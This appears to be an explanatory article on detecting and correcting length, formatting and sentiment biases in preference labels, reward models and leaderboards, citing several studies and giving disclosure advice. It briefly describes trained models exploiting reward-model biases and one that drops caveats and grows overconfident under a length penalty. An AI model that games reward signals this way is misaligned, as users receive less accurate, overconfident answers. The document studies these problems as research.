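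An experiment can supply the right weight. If researchers add padding to randomly chosen answers without changing the information, each unit of padding raises the score by 0.2. The analyst can then subtract 0.2 × length and recover *i* exactly. The analyst could also get 0.2 by measuring the information in each answer and including it in the formula, but a poor measure would leave the estimate between 0.2 and 0.7.

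The experimental weight applies only to similar raters and similar padding, and it could be negative. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people tended to reject answers that a model had lengthened, so rewarding brevity further would move the scores away from what those people wanted.

### Corrections inside reward models

Developers can adjust a reward model's scores in a similar way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three methods that don't require retraining. One subtracts a fixed amount per character. Another estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend, much as in the example. The third, which the paper introduces, finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and three other surface features, then holds those neurons at their typical values. The table shows how often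 two reward models picked the better answer when it was more polished than the alternative (easy) and when it was plainer (hard).

| Correction | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard | GRM, easy | GRM, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| Subtracting the length trend | 59.6% | 80.1% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Holding neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% | 86.2% | 47.6% |

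Subtracting the trend nearly equalized the two columns for GRM, but for FsfairX it turned a bias toward polished answers into a bias against them. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the reversal. Holding neurons fixed avoided this trade-off, but it barely changed FsfairX's bias.

The ranking of the corrections also depended on the test. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label new data, trained a Llama model on the labels, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the Llama model's answers with its own. The fixed penalty gave the highest win rate when the test adjusted for length (44.0%) and the lowest when it didn't (46.9%). Holding neurons fixed gave the highest unadjusted win rate (51.2%) but raised the adjusted rate much less, to 39.5%. Developers therefore have to decide whether longer answers deserve credit before choosing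 between the two.

Deciding whether to model or accept a bias is easier in math, because answers are right or wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) stated in *One Bias After Another* that length should make no difference when correctness is the same. They gave five reward models wrong answers paired with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). An older model gave verbose answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, gave verbose answers lower scores and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

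Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated verbose from concise correct answers, and removed it. This reduced both kinds of length bias without making the models less accurate on concise answers. A similar correction reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. The method failed for sycophancy because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

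Training with correctness labels can also help. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) corrected length bias in a reward model that scores each step of a math solution. It combined a length penalty with a second model that estimates the part of the score due to length, and trained both models on labels showing which steps were correct. The corrected reward model then chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. On one math test, its choices were right 49.2% of the time, up from 44.8%, and they were 44% shorter. A length penalty alone left accuracy at 44.8%, and subtracting the length trend lowered it to 39.0%.

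A correction that works on existing answers can still fail once a model trains on the corrected scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the harm. One likely reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty trains the model to drop them.

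The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, because the difference depends on what the model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to show that the correction had succeeded.

### Why labels can't identify a bias

Even a perfect estimate of raters' taste for length doesn't show whether that taste is a bias. In the padding example, raters might care only about information and have a bias of 0.2 toward length, or they might value both information and length and have no bias. Both readings predict exactly the same labels. The padding experiment can't separate them either, because it measures the size of the taste, not whether it is legitimate.

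*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It treats behavior as the product of a goal and a decision procedure, which includes a person's biases. Any goal can produce any behavior under some decision procedure, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the real goal. Someone who wants accurate answers and picks them well behaves exactly like someone who wants inaccurate answers and always picks the opposite, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Ruling out the second requires an assumption that can't be inferred from the choices.

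People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them, so calling a preference a bias need not be arbitrary. But developers have to justify the claim using a standard outside the labels, and they have three main kinds.

- **Factual checks** can show whether raters chose a longer answer that contained more errors. They work well for dates, doses and math, but they can't settle how warm a letter should be.
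- **Later outcomes** can show whether an answer helped. Code may pass its tests, or a doctor may confirm a diagnosis. Outcomes take time to collect, and they also depend on what the user does with the answer.
- **A declared policy** defines what the developer wants, for example that a confident tone should earn no credit. It doesn't show what raters value, but it lets others see the choice and dispute it.

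Standards for judging responses can conflict. Fact-checkers may find two explanations equally accurate, while students learn more from the longer one. Whether a preference for the longer one is a bias then depends on whether the developer is aiming for accuracy or for learning, and collecting more preference labels can't settle that.

### Rewarding substance or respecting choices

The case for adjusting is that people use rankings and reward models to find models that give correct and useful answers. If bold text wins votes, a developer can raise a model's ranking by adding more of it without improving anything else. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this concern, though they can't tell from their data how much this happens. Training can make the problem worse by amplifying small preferences.

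The argument against removing the effect of formatting is that it overrides users' choices. Li and colleagues themselves note that how a model says something is part of what people prefer. Formatting can also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved learning on average, although those studies concerned teaching materials, not choices between chatbots.

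The same argument can arise over almost any feature. Arena, which runs the leaderboard that Li and colleagues adjusted, has also adjusted it for the sentiment of answers, while warning that positive answers may be better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time doesn't indicate whether an answer is accurate, but users may reasonably care how long they wait for a reply.

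A leaderboard can show rankings both with and without an adjustment for a bias, but training with a reward model requires a single score for each answer. The reward model's developer therefore has to decide which features of an answer should affect its score, and test whether the finished model follows that decision.

### Grounds for leaving a bias alone

The clearest reason to accept an influence on preference labels is that it is part of what the labels are meant to measure, such as a preference for detail that raters share with users. That preference still needs limits in training, because raters who prefer 300 words to 150 may not prefer 3,000. Developers should test longer answers before letting a reward model favor them.

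A bias may also be accepted when its effect is small compared with the cost of correcting it. Suppose a friendly greeting might raise an answer's share of the votes from 50% to 51%. Confirming that in an experiment would take about 19,600 independent labels, or $9,800 at 50 cents each. That money might do more good if spent on fact-checking. But developers shouldn't judge the size of an effect from the labels alone, because training can amplify it. If reinforcement learning reached its theoretical optimum with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1, a 51% preference would multiply the odds of producing the favored answer by about 1.5. If greetings become much more common after training, the effect was too large to ignore.

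Developers should also leave a bias alone if the available correction adds a worse error, as it did in the padding example and the Llama experiment. A milder correction might still help. To find out, a developer can train small models with several strengths of correction, including none, and check them all against the same outside standard.

### What to disclose

A leaderboard that adjusts for style should publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, and state what the adjustment may remove along with the bias. It should also list the features, explain how the analysts measured them, and give the weights with their margins of error. Readers need to know whether the weights came from an experiment or from ordinary votes, because a length weight estimated from ordinary votes can include the value of the extra information in longer answers. MedArena's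 report gives most of this, but its table of adjusted ratings omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the text ranks first after adjustment.

Developers who correct a reward model should name the target and the outside standard they used to check it. They should report results on answers a model writes after training on the corrected scores, not only on old answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. Developers who accept a bias should publish its estimated size and their reason for leaving it in, so that people who use the data for another purpose can decide whether that reason still applies.
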